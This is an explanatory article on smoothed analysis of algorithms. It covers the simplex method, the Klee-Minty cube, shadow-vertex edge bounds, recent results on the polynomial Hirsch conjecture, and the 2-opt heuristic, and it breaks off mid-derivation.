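# Smoothed analysis: guarantees between the worst case and the average case

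## What lies between a worst-case and an average-case guarantee?

Smoothed analysis is a method in theoretical computer science for judging how well an algorithm performs. An adversary picks an input to make the algorithm perform as badly as possible, and the numbers in that input are then changed slightly at random. The method measures the algorithm's expected use of a resource, usually running time, on the changed input. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain the speed of the simplex method, an optimization procedure that is fast in practice but takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs. Researchers have since applied smoothed analysis to clustering, route planning, games and machine learning.

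### The worst case and the average case

An algorithm takes different amounts of time on different inputs, even when the inputs have the same size. Anyone who wants one number per input size has to decide how to boil all those times down. The usual choice is the maximum. Write $X_n$ for the set of inputs of size $n$ and $C(x)$ for the cost of running the algorithm on input $x$. A worst-case guarantee is an upper bound on

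$$\max_{x \in X_n} C(x),$$

so it holds for every allowed input, and nobody needs to know where the inputs come from. For a sorting routine like MergeSort, which takes about $n \log n$ steps whether or not the list is already in order, this is nearly all a user could want.

A worst-case guarantee is much less useful when running time varies widely between inputs of the same size, because a single very slow input determines the guarantee. The famous example is linear programming, which means making a linear quantity (such as profit) as large as possible within linear limits (such as hours and materials). The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region the limits allow. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which it takes exponentially many steps, with each extra variable roughly doubling the work. The ellipsoid method has a polynomial worst-case guarantee, meaning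 a bound like $n^3$ whose exponent stays fixed as $n$ grows. But it is much slower than simplex on the programs people actually have, so anyone who chose between the two by their worst-case guarantees would pick the wrong one.

Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls the model of data implicit in worst-case analysis "Murphy's Law", meaning that the input is whatever hurts the chosen algorithm most. Outside security applications, he considers this "a rather paranoid and incoherent way to think" about a computational problem. In security applications, some inputs do come from people who want the algorithm to fail.

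The obvious alternative is to average. An average-case guarantee is an upper bound on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_n}[C(x)],$$

the expected cost when inputs come from one fixed probability distribution $\mu_n$. Now a few freak inputs do little harm, provided they are rare enough for their cost. The trouble is the choice of $\mu_n$. Ideally it would be the distribution of inputs that occur in practice, but Manthey and Röglin, in *Smoothed Analysis*, point out that this distribution differs from one application to the next, that usually nobody knows it even for a single application, and that if somebody did, it would probably have no formula clean enough to prove anything with. Analysts therefore fall back on convenient distributions such as independent Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers.

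The random inputs that are convenient to analyze are unusual, though. An image made of independent random pixels looks like grey static, unlike any photograph. Large random matrices also have very particular properties with overwhelming probability, and many average-case proofs rely on those properties.

In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time on average. But the linear programs in those proofs differ greatly in structure from the ones people solve, so *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes the average-case explanation of the method's speed as incomplete.

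*Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2008) also makes a sharper objection, that an average over all inputs gives almost no information about any small neighborhood of inputs. Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The inputs that agree with a given one to within 0.05 in every number fill at most $0.1^{100} = 10^{-100}$ of the space. An algorithm could take $10^{90}$ steps on every one of them and still add no more than $10^{-10}$ of a step to the uniform average. The average-case guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless to a factory whose planning problems all fall in that neighborhood.

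### How the idea arose

Smoothed analysis grew out of Spielman and Teng's failed attempts to improve the simplex method, as Spielman recalls in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What is smoothed analysis?* They were struck by how hard it was to build inputs on which simplex is slow. Even the three-dimensional examples looked bizarre, and they began to suspect that they could define what made them so. As Teng put it, nobody could build such an example while wearing boxing gloves.

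Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng presented smoothed analysis at a computer science conference in 2001, using a name the mathematician Alan Edelman had suggested. Their main theorem was that one version of the simplex algorithm runs in expected polynomial time when a little random noise is added to every number in the linear program.

Earlier models also combined an adversary with chance. In the early 1980s Haimovich and Adler each studied linear programs with a worst-case constraint matrix and random directions for the inequalities. Spielman and Teng count this work as a precursor because it also takes a maximum over averages, but flipping an inequality produces a radically different linear program, so the randomness does not resemble a small error. In other models, an adversary writes a string of bits and some of the bits are then flipped at random. Computer scientists use the term semi-random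 model for any model in which an adversary and chance each decide part of the input. Smoothed analysis is the semi-random model suited to numerical inputs.

### The model, move by move

The adversary moves first. Knowing the algorithm, it picks a base input $x$, which is just a list of numbers. Chance then adds an independent random error to each number. The algorithm runs on the result, and its cost is $C$. Repeating this many times with the same $x$ and fresh errors gives an average cost for that base input, and the adversary's goal is to find the base input for which this average is highest. As a formula, the smoothed complexity is

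$$\sup_{x \in X_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,C(x + \sigma g)\,\big].$$

Here $g$ is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the noise. The supremum, "sup", is the maximum or, if no input attains one, the smallest number that the values never exceed.

The adversary has to choose $x$ before the noise is drawn. If it could see the noise first, it would choose $x$ to cancel the noise out.

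The definition also has to tie the noise to the size of the input, because multiplying every number in a linear program by a million leaves the problem essentially the same but makes a fixed amount of noise a million times less significant. Spielman and Teng do this by multiplying $\sigma$ by the magnitude of $x$. Another convention, used as an example in Roughgarden's *Smoothed Analysis of Local Search* (2017), is to keep the base input between −1 and 1.

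The worst-case and average-case guarantees are the two extremes of this measure. When $\sigma = 0$, there is no noise, and the formula gives the worst-case maximum. As $\sigma$ becomes very large, the noise dominates $x$, the adversary's choice stops mattering, and the measure approaches an average case with Gaussian inputs. The interesting range is small but nonzero $\sigma$. If we plot running time as height over the space of inputs, adding noise smooths the surface, lowering thin spikes much more than broad plateaus. The smoothed complexity is the maximum height of the smoothed surface. This smoothing is the source of the name, according to Spielman and Teng's survey, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*.

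René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proposed a more general version that isn't limited to Gaussian noise. The adversary picks a probability distribution for each number instead of a base value, and the only restriction is that the density can be at most $\varphi$. Density is probability per unit of length, so a number lands in any interval of length $w$ with probability at most $\varphi w$. The adversary therefore can't choose a number exactly. The most it can concentrate a number is to spread it evenly over an interval of length $1/\varphi$, which it can place anywhere.

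For numbers between 0 and 1, $\varphi = 1$ leaves only the uniform distribution, which is an average case, and a huge $\varphi$ lets the adversary aim almost perfectly. A small $\varphi$ therefore means a lot of noise. The density of a Gaussian peaks at about $0.4/\sigma$, so $\varphi$ plays the part that $1/\sigma$ plays in the original model. (A related cap, $K$, limits how far an adversary can raise the probability of any event above its value under a reference distribution.)

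The noise can also be limited to part of the input. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) studies two-player games on a network in which every link carries a reward. The adversary chooses the network and sets initial rewards between −1 and 1, and the noise then changes only the rewards. This makes sense because it is not clear what a slightly wrong network would be.

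An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if the formula above is at most some fixed polynomial in the input size $n$ and in $1/\sigma$ (or $\varphi$). Suppose the bound is $n^3/\sigma^2$. Dividing $\sigma$ by 10 then multiplies the bound by 100, a large but manageable increase, and with $\sigma = 1/n$ the bound becomes $n^5$. Bläser and Manthey (2012) explain in *Smoothed Complexity Theory* that when $\sigma$ is one over a polynomial in $n$, the adversary controls roughly the leading $\log n$ binary digits of each number, and the rest are random. With $n = 1000$ and $\sigma = 1/1000$, the adversary controls about three decimal digits.

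One could require a stronger bound, polynomial in $\log(1/\sigma)$, which would grow only slowly as the noise shrinks. Spielman and Teng considered this but decided it was too strong. Such a bound would stay polynomial even with exponentially small noise, and they note that for linear programming it would convert into a polynomial worst-case guarantee.

### An example with one bad interval

Suppose an algorithm's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and $n$ measures the size of the problem. The algorithm takes $n$ steps except on one bad interval of length $2^{-n}$, where it takes $2^n$ steps. Its worst-case running time is therefore $2^n$ steps. For $n = 60$ that is about $10^{18}$ steps, or 36 years at a billion steps per second.

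Now let chance spread the input evenly over an interval of width $1/\varphi$. The adversary will of course place that interval on top of the bad one. Even so, the input lands in the bad interval with probability at most $\varphi \cdot 2^{-n}$, and the expected cost is at most

$$n + \varphi \cdot 2^{-n} \cdot 2^{n} = n + \varphi.$$

The two exponentials cancel. With noise of width 0.001, $\varphi = 1000$, and the search that took 36 years now takes at most 1,060 steps in expectation. The same argument works for Gaussian noise, whose density never exceeds $0.4/\sigma$, so the expected number of steps is below $n + 1/\sigma$ if inputs pushed outside the range also take $n$ steps. Setting $\varphi = 1$ gives about $n + 1$, the uniform average, and once $\varphi$ reaches $2^n$, the noise fits inside the bad interval and the number of steps returns to $2^n$.

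Noise does not always make a slow algorithm fast. Suppose we keep the same running times but rearrange the bad inputs, cutting the range into $2^n$ tiny cells and making the first hundredth of every cell bad. Any noise wide enough to cover many cells now hits a bad input about one time in a hundred, whichever base input the adversary picks, and the expected running time is about $2^n/100$. For $n = 60$ that is still more than four months of computing. More noise does not help, because the uniform average is just as bad. The expected running time depends on the share of bad inputs near the base input multiplied by the running time on those inputs, and here the share stays fixed while the running time grows exponentially with $n$.

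Small changes to the input remove the hard cases of some real problems but not of others. *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes both kinds. Some of its hard cases depend on an interval so narrow that rounding errors would almost surely erase it, while others survive a small change to every number. *From smoothed analysis to backward error* (2026) proves that noise does not help an algorithm solve a system of $n$ linear equations accurately if the algorithm may only multiply the system's matrix by vectors. The number of multiplications still grows at least in proportion to $n$, whatever bounded noise one adds without looking at the matrix, because a completely random matrix is already hard for such algorithms.

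The cancellation in the one-interval example is also fragile. Suppose a slower implementation squares every running time. Ordinary inputs then take $n^2$ steps instead of $n$, which is still polynomial, but inputs in the bad interval take $2^{2n}$ steps instead of $2^n$, and the expected running time rises to about $n^2 + \varphi \cdot 2^n$. The smoothed complexity goes from polynomial to exponential, although the bad inputs are exactly as rare as before.

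For this reason, Bläser and Manthey define which problems count as easy in the smoothed sense by using the expectation of $C^{\varepsilon}$, the cost raised to some fixed small power, rather than the plain expectation. This expectation must stay within a polynomial bound. Taking $\varepsilon = 1/2$ undoes the squaring and brings back $n + \varphi$. In effect, their condition requires very long running times to be correspondingly improbable, which is arguably closer to what a user cares about.

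### The guarantee concerns the perturbed input

A smoothed guarantee bounds the algorithm's expected running time on $x$ plus noise, but not on $x$ itself. The example algorithm still takes the full $2^n$ steps when given an unperturbed number from the bad interval. Even for the perturbed input, the guarantee bounds only the average. If the expected running time is $T$, at most one noise draw in a hundred can lead to a running time of $100T$ or more, but such draws can happen. As Spielman and Teng's survey puts it, the algorithm does well on "almost all inputs in every small neighborhood". A worst-case guarantee would cover every input, while an average-case guarantee could leave whole neighborhoods where the algorithm is slow.

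Whether this guarantee is good enough depends on where the input comes from. Roughgarden defends the model using the example of linear programs in business. The "ground truth" program has the exact costs, inventories and future demands, but people can only estimate these quantities, so the program they solve is already a perturbed version of the true one. On this reading, the guarantee covers the input that people run, and the base input is the true program, which they never see. The argument doesn't apply when the numbers are exact, as when they encode a logical puzzle.

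People asked Spielman early on whether one could deliberately add noise to an exact input and solve the perturbed problem instead. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview, he said this doesn't work for linear programs, because on the bad instances a small perturbation changes the answer a lot, so the computer would quickly solve a different problem. A reader replied below the interview that if the numbers come from measurements, and errors of that size can change the answer, then the exact answer was probably of little use anyway. That seems right for measured data, but Spielman's objection still holds for exact data.

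## Why does a little noise make the simplex method fast?

George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947. The proof that noise makes it fast is mostly geometric and reduces to counting the edges of a polygon.

### Corners, edges and pivot rules

Suppose a workshop makes $x$ tables and $y$ chairs a day, with a profit of 3 on each table and 2 on each chair. It can sell at most three of each, and it has enough staff for four pieces of furniture in all. Its linear program is

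$$\text{maximize } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 3,\;\; y \le 3,\;\; x + y \le 4,\;\; x \ge 0,\;\; y \ge 0.$$

The plans that satisfy all five constraints form a five-sided region with corners at (0,0), (3,0), (3,1), (1,3) and (0,3). Profit changes at a steady rate in any direction, so at least one corner has the highest possible profit. The best corner is (3,1), with a profit of 11.

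The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a neighboring corner with a higher profit until no neighbor is better. Each move is called a pivot step. Because the region has no dents, a corner that has no better neighbor is the best corner overall. At (0,0), both edges lead to a higher profit, so the method needs a pivot rule to choose between them. Dantzig's original rule increases the variable that adds the most profit per unit. Here that variable is the number of tables, so the method moves to (3,0) and then to (3,1), which takes two steps. Starting with chairs would take three.

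With $d$ variables and $n$ constraints, a corner is a point where $d$ of the constraints hold exactly, and a pivot step swaps one of those constraints for another. A 50-dimensional cube has only 100 constraints but about $10^{15}$ corners. Yet the observed number of pivot steps grows roughly in proportion to $d + n$, according to Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*. For a program the size of this cube, that would be hundreds of steps.

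### The Klee-Minty cube

Klee and Minty's bad example is a cube with slightly tilted sides. In two variables, with a small tilt of 0.1, one version of it is

$$\text{maximize } x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad 0.1\,x_1 \le x_2 \le 1 - 0.1\,x_1.$$

The corners are (0,0), (1, 0.1), (1, 0.9) and (0,1), and the goal is to maximize the height, $x_2$. One edge leads directly from (0,0) to the top at (0,1). But if the pivot rule always changes the lowest-numbered variable that gives any improvement, the method starts at (0,0) by changing $x_1$, which raises the height by 0.1, and takes three steps to reach the top, visiting all four corners.

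A third variable with $0.1\,x_2 \le x_3 \le 1 - 0.1\,x_2$ gives the region a floor and a ceiling, each a copy of the two-variable shape. If the goal is to maximize $x_3$, the same rule visits all four corners of the floor, moves up to the ceiling, and visits its four corners in reverse order. That makes 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 steps. Each further variable doubles the number of steps and adds one, so the rule takes $2^d - 1$ steps with $d$ variables. With 30 variables and 60 constraints, it takes more than a billion steps, although a single edge still joins the start to the finish.

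A better rule would take that edge, but other constructions defeat other rules. *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Dadush and Huiberts, 2019) explains that deformed cubes like this one defeat most classical pivot rules. More recent constructions, based on models of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, defeat rules that choose at random or remember where they have been. The best proven worst-case guarantee for a simplex method is $2^{\sqrt{d \log(1+n/d)}}$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

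The cube relies on tiny differences in height. With 30 variables, the first step of the long route raises $x_{30}$ by $0.1^{29} = 10^{-29}$. The floor under $x_{30}$ does not depend directly on $x_1$, but adding noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ to every coefficient tilts it by about a thousandth in the $x_1$ direction. The tilt is equally likely to be up or down, and its effect is far larger than the gain of $10^{-29}$. Huiberts and her coauthors point out that even the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic is enough to spoil large versions of these examples.

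Spielman and Teng note that exponentially small noise leaves the cubes intact, so for these pivot rules the smoothed complexity must grow at least polynomially in $1/\sigma$. Larger noise ruins the cubes, but that proves little by itself, since the adversary can choose a different linear program.

### What the average-case proofs left behind

Of the average-case analyses, Karl Heinz Borgwardt's, from the late 1970s and 1980s, was the most useful for the smoothed proof. He drew the constraints independently from a distribution with no preferred direction. For Gaussian constraints, he showed that the path described below has about $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ steps when $n$ is very large compared with $d$.

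Haimovich and Adler flipped the direction of each inequality at random and got an even better result. The path from the worst corner to the best has an expected length at most proportional to the smaller of $d$ and $n$. But Dadush and Huiberts mention that almost all programs in that model have no solution once $n$ is somewhat larger than $d$. For example, fifty hyperplanes cut ten-dimensional space into at most 13.4 billion pieces, while there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, ways to choose the directions of the inequalities. Each piece corresponds to one choice, so at most about one program in 84,000 has a feasible point. Most people who use linear programming work with problems that are feasible far more often.

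Borgwardt's random linear programs do not look like real ones either. But Spielman and Teng built their proof on a pivot rule he had found, whose path can be described without following it step by step.

### The shadow vertex rule

Gass and Saaty proposed the rule in 1955. Suppose we want to maximize an objective $c$, and we already know a corner that is optimal for some other objective $c'$. The rule turns $c'$ gradually into $c$ by maximizing the blend

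$$c_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,c' + \lambda\, c$$

while $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. The current corner stays optimal for a while. At the moment when a neighbor draws level with it, the method moves to that neighbor.

In the workshop, take $c'$ to be $-x + y$, for which the best corner is (0,3). The blend with the real profit $3x + 2y$ is $(4\lambda - 1)x + (1 + \lambda)y$. At $\lambda = 1/4$ the coefficient of $x$ reaches zero, so (1,3) ties with (0,3) and the method moves to (1,3). At $\lambda = 2/3$ the two coefficients are equal, so (3,1) ties with (1,3) and the method moves to (3,1). The best corner does not change again before $\lambda = 1$, so the method finishes at (3,1) after two pivot steps.

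With two variables, the method moves along the edge of the region. With more variables, we can project the region onto the plane that contains $c'$ and $c$, and its shadow is a polygon. Every blended objective lies in that plane, so its value at a corner depends only on where the corner projects. A corner that is optimal for some blend therefore projects to a vertex of the polygon. As $\lambda$ rises, the method moves around the polygon in one direction and never returns to a vertex it has left. The number of pivot steps is then at most the number of vertices, which for a polygon equals the number of edges.

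This gets around two obstacles that Spielman and Teng describe. They started from the intuition that noise rarely leaves a corner nearly flat, and that the method makes real progress whenever it rounds a corner that isn't flat. But most sets of $d$ constraints do not meet at a corner of the region, so a statement about most sets might fail for the ones that do. And even if most corners are sharp, a simplex method might happen to visit the flat ones. With the shadow, the only corners that matter are those that are optimal for some objective in a known plane, and one can bound the probability that such a corner is nearly flat.

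In the worst case the shadow can have $2^d$ vertices, which is about a billion for 30 variables. The turns at the vertices of a convex polygon add up to 360 degrees, so the average turn would be less than a millionth of a degree. A shape that delicate seems unlikely to survive random errors in its sides.

### Why noise limits the number of edges

In the smoothed model for linear programs, the coefficients and limit of each constraint form a vector of length at most 1, and the noise falls on all of these numbers but not on the objective. (The noise also lands on coefficients that were zero, which is hard to square with real programs, where most coefficients are zero.)

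Most of the proofs count the edges of a related polygon instead of the vertices of the shadow. Suppose every limit equals 1, so that each constraint has the form $a_i \cdot x \le 1$, where the list of coefficients $a_i$ can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. The shadow plane slices the smallest convex set containing these $n$ points, and the slice is a polygon. The shadow has at most one more vertex than this polygon has edges.

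Spielman and Teng drew rays from the origin across the slice. They showed that two rays separated by a small angle hit different edges with probability at most proportional to that angle. Dividing the full circle into very small angles and adding up the probabilities gives an upper bound on the expected number of edges.

Dadush and Huiberts found a simpler way to count the edges, by dividing the perimeter of the slice by the length of an edge. The points $a_i$ started within distance 1 of the origin, so the slice fits in a disk of radius slightly over 1, and its perimeter is at most a little over $2\pi$. An edge appears where the plane crosses a flat face of the body spanned by $d$ of the noisy points. The noise makes it unlikely that the face is extremely thin or that the plane crosses it only near its boundary. An edge that appears therefore has an expected length of at least about $\sigma^2/(d^2\sqrt{\log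 n})$, so the expected number of edges is at most about $d^2\sqrt{\log n}/\sigma^2$.

That count is higher than it needs to be, because it treats every edge as if it were as short as the shortest. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang improved it by using angles as well as lengths. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) applies the idea to the shadow itself, where it is easiest to see.

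Suppose the method has just moved from a vertex $p_1$ of the shadow to the next vertex $p_2$. Some blended objective is largest at $p_2$. Turn the page so that this objective points up, and suppose we know that $p_1$ lies at least $\varepsilon$ below $p_2$. Pick a threshold length $\rho$. If the edge from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is shorter than $\rho$, it climbs by $\varepsilon$ over a distance of less than $\rho$. After $p_2$ the outline has to head down again, so it turns at $p_2$ by an angle of at least $\varepsilon/\rho$. All the turns add up to $2\pi$, so there are at most $2\pi\rho/\varepsilon$ vertices like this. If the edge is longer than $\rho$, it uses up perimeter. For a polygon inside a circle of radius 1, there is room for at most $2\pi/\rho$ such edges. The total is therefore at most

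$$\frac{2\pi}{\rho} + \frac{2\pi\rho}{\varepsilon},$$

which is smallest at $\rho = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where it equals $4\pi/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ that gives about 12,600 edges. If we used only the fact that every edge is at least $\varepsilon$ long, the limit would be 6.3 million. (Real shadows need not fit in such a circle. Bach and Huiberts handle this by measuring lengths relative to the distance from the origin, which costs extra factors of $d$ and $\log n$.)

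The drop $\varepsilon$ is roughly the product of two properties of a corner, slack and pressure. Slack is the room left in the constraints that do not meet at the corner. The noise ensures that, for at least 80% of the corners on the path, every such constraint has slack of at least $\sigma/(5000\,d^{3/2}(\ln n)^{3/2})$ times the corner's distance from the origin. Pressure is how strongly the objective presses against each of the $d$ constraints that do meet there. If it barely presses against one of them, the method can move away from that constraint to a corner that is almost as good as the current one.

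Earlier proofs had to get both properties from the noise in the constraints, and according to Bach and Huiberts, each property added a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\sigma}$ to the bound. Their algorithm draws its starting objective at random, so one of the two directions that define the shadow plane is random regardless of the noise. That alone guarantees enough pressure at 99% of the corners on the path. As a result, $\varepsilon$ shrinks only in proportion to $\sigma$, and the number of pivot steps grows as $1/\sqrt{\sigma}$.

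### Finding a corner to start from

So far we have assumed that a suitable starting corner is available. In the workshop, (0,0) is an obvious choice, but a general program may not have one, and its constraints may even contradict each other. Simplex methods therefore have two phases. The first finds a corner or shows that none exists, and the second walks from that corner to the optimum.

This is hard in a smoothed proof because the edge count applies only to a plane fixed in advance. The natural approach is to find a corner of the perturbed program and choose a $c'$ that makes it optimal, but both $c'$ and the plane onto which the region casts its shadow then depend on the noise. The plane might be correlated with the noise in a way that makes the shadow complicated.

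Spielman and Teng first solved the program with artificial limits, chosen so that a random set of $d$ constraints would meet at a corner, and then gradually moved the limits to their real values. To deal with the correlation, they treated the noise as a large perturbation, which nearly determines the plane, followed by a much smaller one that barely moves the plane but still provides fresh randomness for counting the edges.

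The problem of getting started accounts for most of the size of the exponents in the final bound. The bound on the size of the shadow grows as $\sigma^{-6}d^3n$, but the algorithm has to apply it with $\sigma$ replaced by roughly $\sigma^5/(d^{8.5}n^{14})$. Substituting this value and multiplying by a further factor of $nd$ gives the notorious total of $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$ pivot steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

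Roman Vershynin removed most of this extra work in 2009. His algorithm sets all the limits to 1 and adds $d$ random constraints, which create a known corner that does not depend on the noise. If the added constraints cut off the optimum, it draws new ones and tries again. Bach and Huiberts adapt this into three phases. They solve the program for a random objective with all limits equal to 1, then move to the real limits, and finally turn the random objective into the real one. Every walk starts or ends at a random objective, as their edge count requires.

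### From $\sigma^{-30}$ to $\sigma^{-1/2}$

The table shows the leading term of each successive limit on the expected size of the shadow, on which the pivot counts depend. The last column is for a program with $d = 100$ variables, $n = 1000$ constraints and $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, and omits constant factors. Amit Deshpande and Spielman proved the limit in the second row, and Vershynin proved the one in the third.

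| Result | Leading term | Effect of dividing $\sigma$ by 10 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | $\sigma^{-6}\,d^3\,n$ | × 1,000,000 | $10^{33}$ |
| Deshpande and Spielman, 2005 | $\sigma^{-2}\,d\,n^2\log n$ | × 100 | $7 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Vershynin, 2009 | $\sigma^{-4}\,d^3$ | × 10,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| Dadush and Huiberts | $\sigma^{-2}\,d^2\sqrt{\log n}$ | × 100 | $3 \times 10^{12}$ |
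| Huiberts and colleagues | $\sigma^{-3/2}\,d^{13/4}\log^{7/4} n$ | × 32 | $9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Bach and Huiberts | $\sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{11/4}\log^{7/4} n$ | × 3.2 | $9 \times 10^{8}$ |

The last column does not fall steadily. Vershynin's bound was a great advance because $n$ appeared only in logarithms, so adding constraints hardly mattered, but its power of $\sigma$ was worse. Similarly, the $\sigma^{-3/2}$ bound has a higher power of $d$ than the $\sigma^{-2}$ bound, so it is better only when the noise is very small compared with the number of variables. In this example it is the weaker of the two. The bound of Bach and Huiberts is far smaller than all the earlier ones here. With the same numbers, Spielman and Teng's full count of pivot steps is about $10^{488}$.

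Even the newest bound is about a million times higher than the thousand or so pivot steps one would expect in practice. Some of that gap may come from slack in the proofs, and some may reflect a real difference, since the theorem covers every base input and only some of those arise in practice. These theorems establish that the expected number of steps is polynomial and how it depends on $\sigma$, but they don't predict a running time.

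They also apply to particular versions of the shadow vertex rule, which theorists like for its geometry. Commercial solvers mostly use other rules. According to Dadush and Huiberts, the dual steepest edge method dominates when a solver works through a long series of similar programs. The shadow argument does not apply to that method, because its path need not follow the outline of one fixed polygon. The theorem therefore explains why real solvers are fast only if other rules benefit from noise in much the same way, which seems plausible but does not follow from the shadow proof.

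### Why the noise dependence can't get much better

Bach and Huiberts show that no pivot rule can improve on $\sigma^{-1/2}$ by more than logarithmic factors if the number of constraints is allowed to be enormous.

Their base input has constraints packed so densely that every direction is within $\sigma$ of one of them. The wrapped body of points is then nearly a ball, and it stays that way after the noise. Each corner of the feasible region corresponds to a flat face of the body, and a pivot step crosses from one face to the next. On a ball of radius 1, the middle of a flat face $\ell$ across lies about $\ell^2/8$ below the round surface. The noisy body stays within about $\sigma$ of the ball, ignoring factors of $d$ and $\log n$, so $\ell$ can be at most about $\sqrt{\sigma}$. A walk from one side of the ball to the other must then cross at least about $1/\sqrt{\sigma}$ faces under any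 pivot rule.

They need $(4/\sigma)^d$ constraints to pack the directions that densely. The constants also weaken the bound. For 10 variables and $\sigma = 10^{-10}$, their formula guarantees only about 1,400 pivot steps, on a program with about $10^{106}$ constraints. They say this should not be read as a statement about real-world performance. Their result shows that no bound can have a lower power of $1/\sigma$ while keeping the dependence on $n$ logarithmic. A better bound remains possible for programs with a realistic number of constraints.

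Huiberts, Lee and Zhang proved an earlier lower bound that needs only $4d - 13$ constraints and also grows as $\sigma^{-1/2}$ until it reaches $2^d$. But it applies only to the shadow vertex rule with a plane fixed in advance. Their computer experiments suggested that the true growth for their example might be as fast as $\sigma^{-3/4}$. If so, no analysis of fixed planes could have reached $\sigma^{-1/2}$, and the random starting objective makes the algorithm faster as well as the proof simpler.

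### The results of November 2026

A pivot rule that is fast on every input would explain the simplex method's speed without any noise. Such a rule can exist only if there is always a short path for it to follow. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether one can always get from any corner to any other along at most $n - d$ edges. In the workshop's region $n - d = 3$, and two edges are always enough.

Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's conjecture. *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) describes a 43-dimensional polytope (a bounded region with flat sides, called facets) that has 86 facets and two corners more than 43 edges apart. But his examples exceed Hirsch's limit by only about 5%, which hardly matters for running time. It matters more whether the distance is always at most some polynomial in $n$ and $d$. The conjecture that it is became known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

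On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, has verified the result. Kalai (2026), who had posed the problem to an open online collaboration in 2010, explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the counterexamples can have twice as many facets as dimensions, like a cube. The distance between corners in these polytopes grows faster than any polynomial, even if each step may cross a low-dimensional face instead of following an edge.

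Each of the older bad examples made only particular pivot rules slow, so another rule might still have been fast. In the new examples, all the paths between certain corners are too long for any pivot rule to be fast. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, concludes that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time in the worst case. Such a method might still avoid exponential time, since Kalai and Kleitman proved in 1992 that a path of at most $n^{\log_2 d + 2}$ edges always exists.

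The smoothed theorem still holds, including for the new polytopes. If we add noise to their constraints, the expected number of pivot steps is again polynomial in $d$, $n$ and $1/\sigma$. The disproof makes the theorem more significant because it proves that, without noise, no choice of pivot rule can guarantee a polynomial number of steps for simplex methods of this kind.

The counterexamples matter little in practice. Huiberts puts the smallest of them in dimension $10^{10^{19}}$, a number with ten billion billion digits, so no computer could store even one corner. She also points out that real solvers work with rounded numbers instead of moving between exact corners, and that some deliberately perturb their own data.

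On the same day, OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on $n$ and $d$. In every polynomial-time method known until then, including the ellipsoid method, that number also grew with the number of digits in the data. The algorithm uses no randomness and answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

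The new algorithm matters more for linear programming than for the smoothed theorem. Linear programs had had a polynomial worst-case guarantee since 1979, but it never explained why the simplex method is fast, and the new algorithm doesn't either. The new algorithm can't be a simplex method that moves only between exact corners, because the other result released that day rules this out.

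## Which other algorithms does the same reasoning cover?

In the simplex proof, a path can be long only if some neighboring corners are almost equally good, and noise makes such corners rare. Many other smoothed proofs have the same structure. The algorithm can be slow only if two quantities computed from the input are almost but not exactly equal, and noise makes that unlikely. The easiest example to follow is a method of planning routes.

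### Exchanging edges in a tour

The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits $n$ cities and returns to the start. The 2-opt heuristic begins with any tour and repeatedly shortens it by removing two edges and joining the two resulting paths the other way. It stops when no such exchange makes the tour shorter.

*Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (Englert, Röglin and Vöcking, 2023) reports that on realistic maps, 2-opt usually takes clearly fewer steps than the square of the number of cities and ends within a few percent of the shortest tour. But it also constructs maps of $16n$ cities in the plane on which 2-opt can take $2^{n+4} - 22$ steps, which is more than $10^{19}$ for 960 cities. The cities form a chain of small groups, and each time one group finishes its exchanges, it resets the next group twice. The number of steps therefore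 doubles from group to group, much as it doubles with each variable of the Klee-Minty cube.

Now suppose that the edge lengths are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary chooses the distribution of each length, but no density may exceed $\varphi$. An exchange that removes edges of lengths $a$ and $b$ and adds edges of lengths $c$ and $d$ shortens the tour by

$$\Delta = a + b - c - d.$$

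With $a$, $b$ and $c$ fixed, $\Delta$ lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only if $d$ falls in a particular interval of length $\varepsilon$, which happens with probability at most $\varphi\varepsilon$. There are fewer than $n^4$ possible exchanges, so the probability that any of them shortens a tour by less than $\varepsilon$ is at most $n^4\varphi\varepsilon$.

The starting tour has length at most $n$, and no tour has negative length. If 2-opt takes at least $t$ steps, one of them must therefore shorten the tour by no more than $n/t$. Writing $T$ for the number of steps and setting $\varepsilon = n/t$, we get

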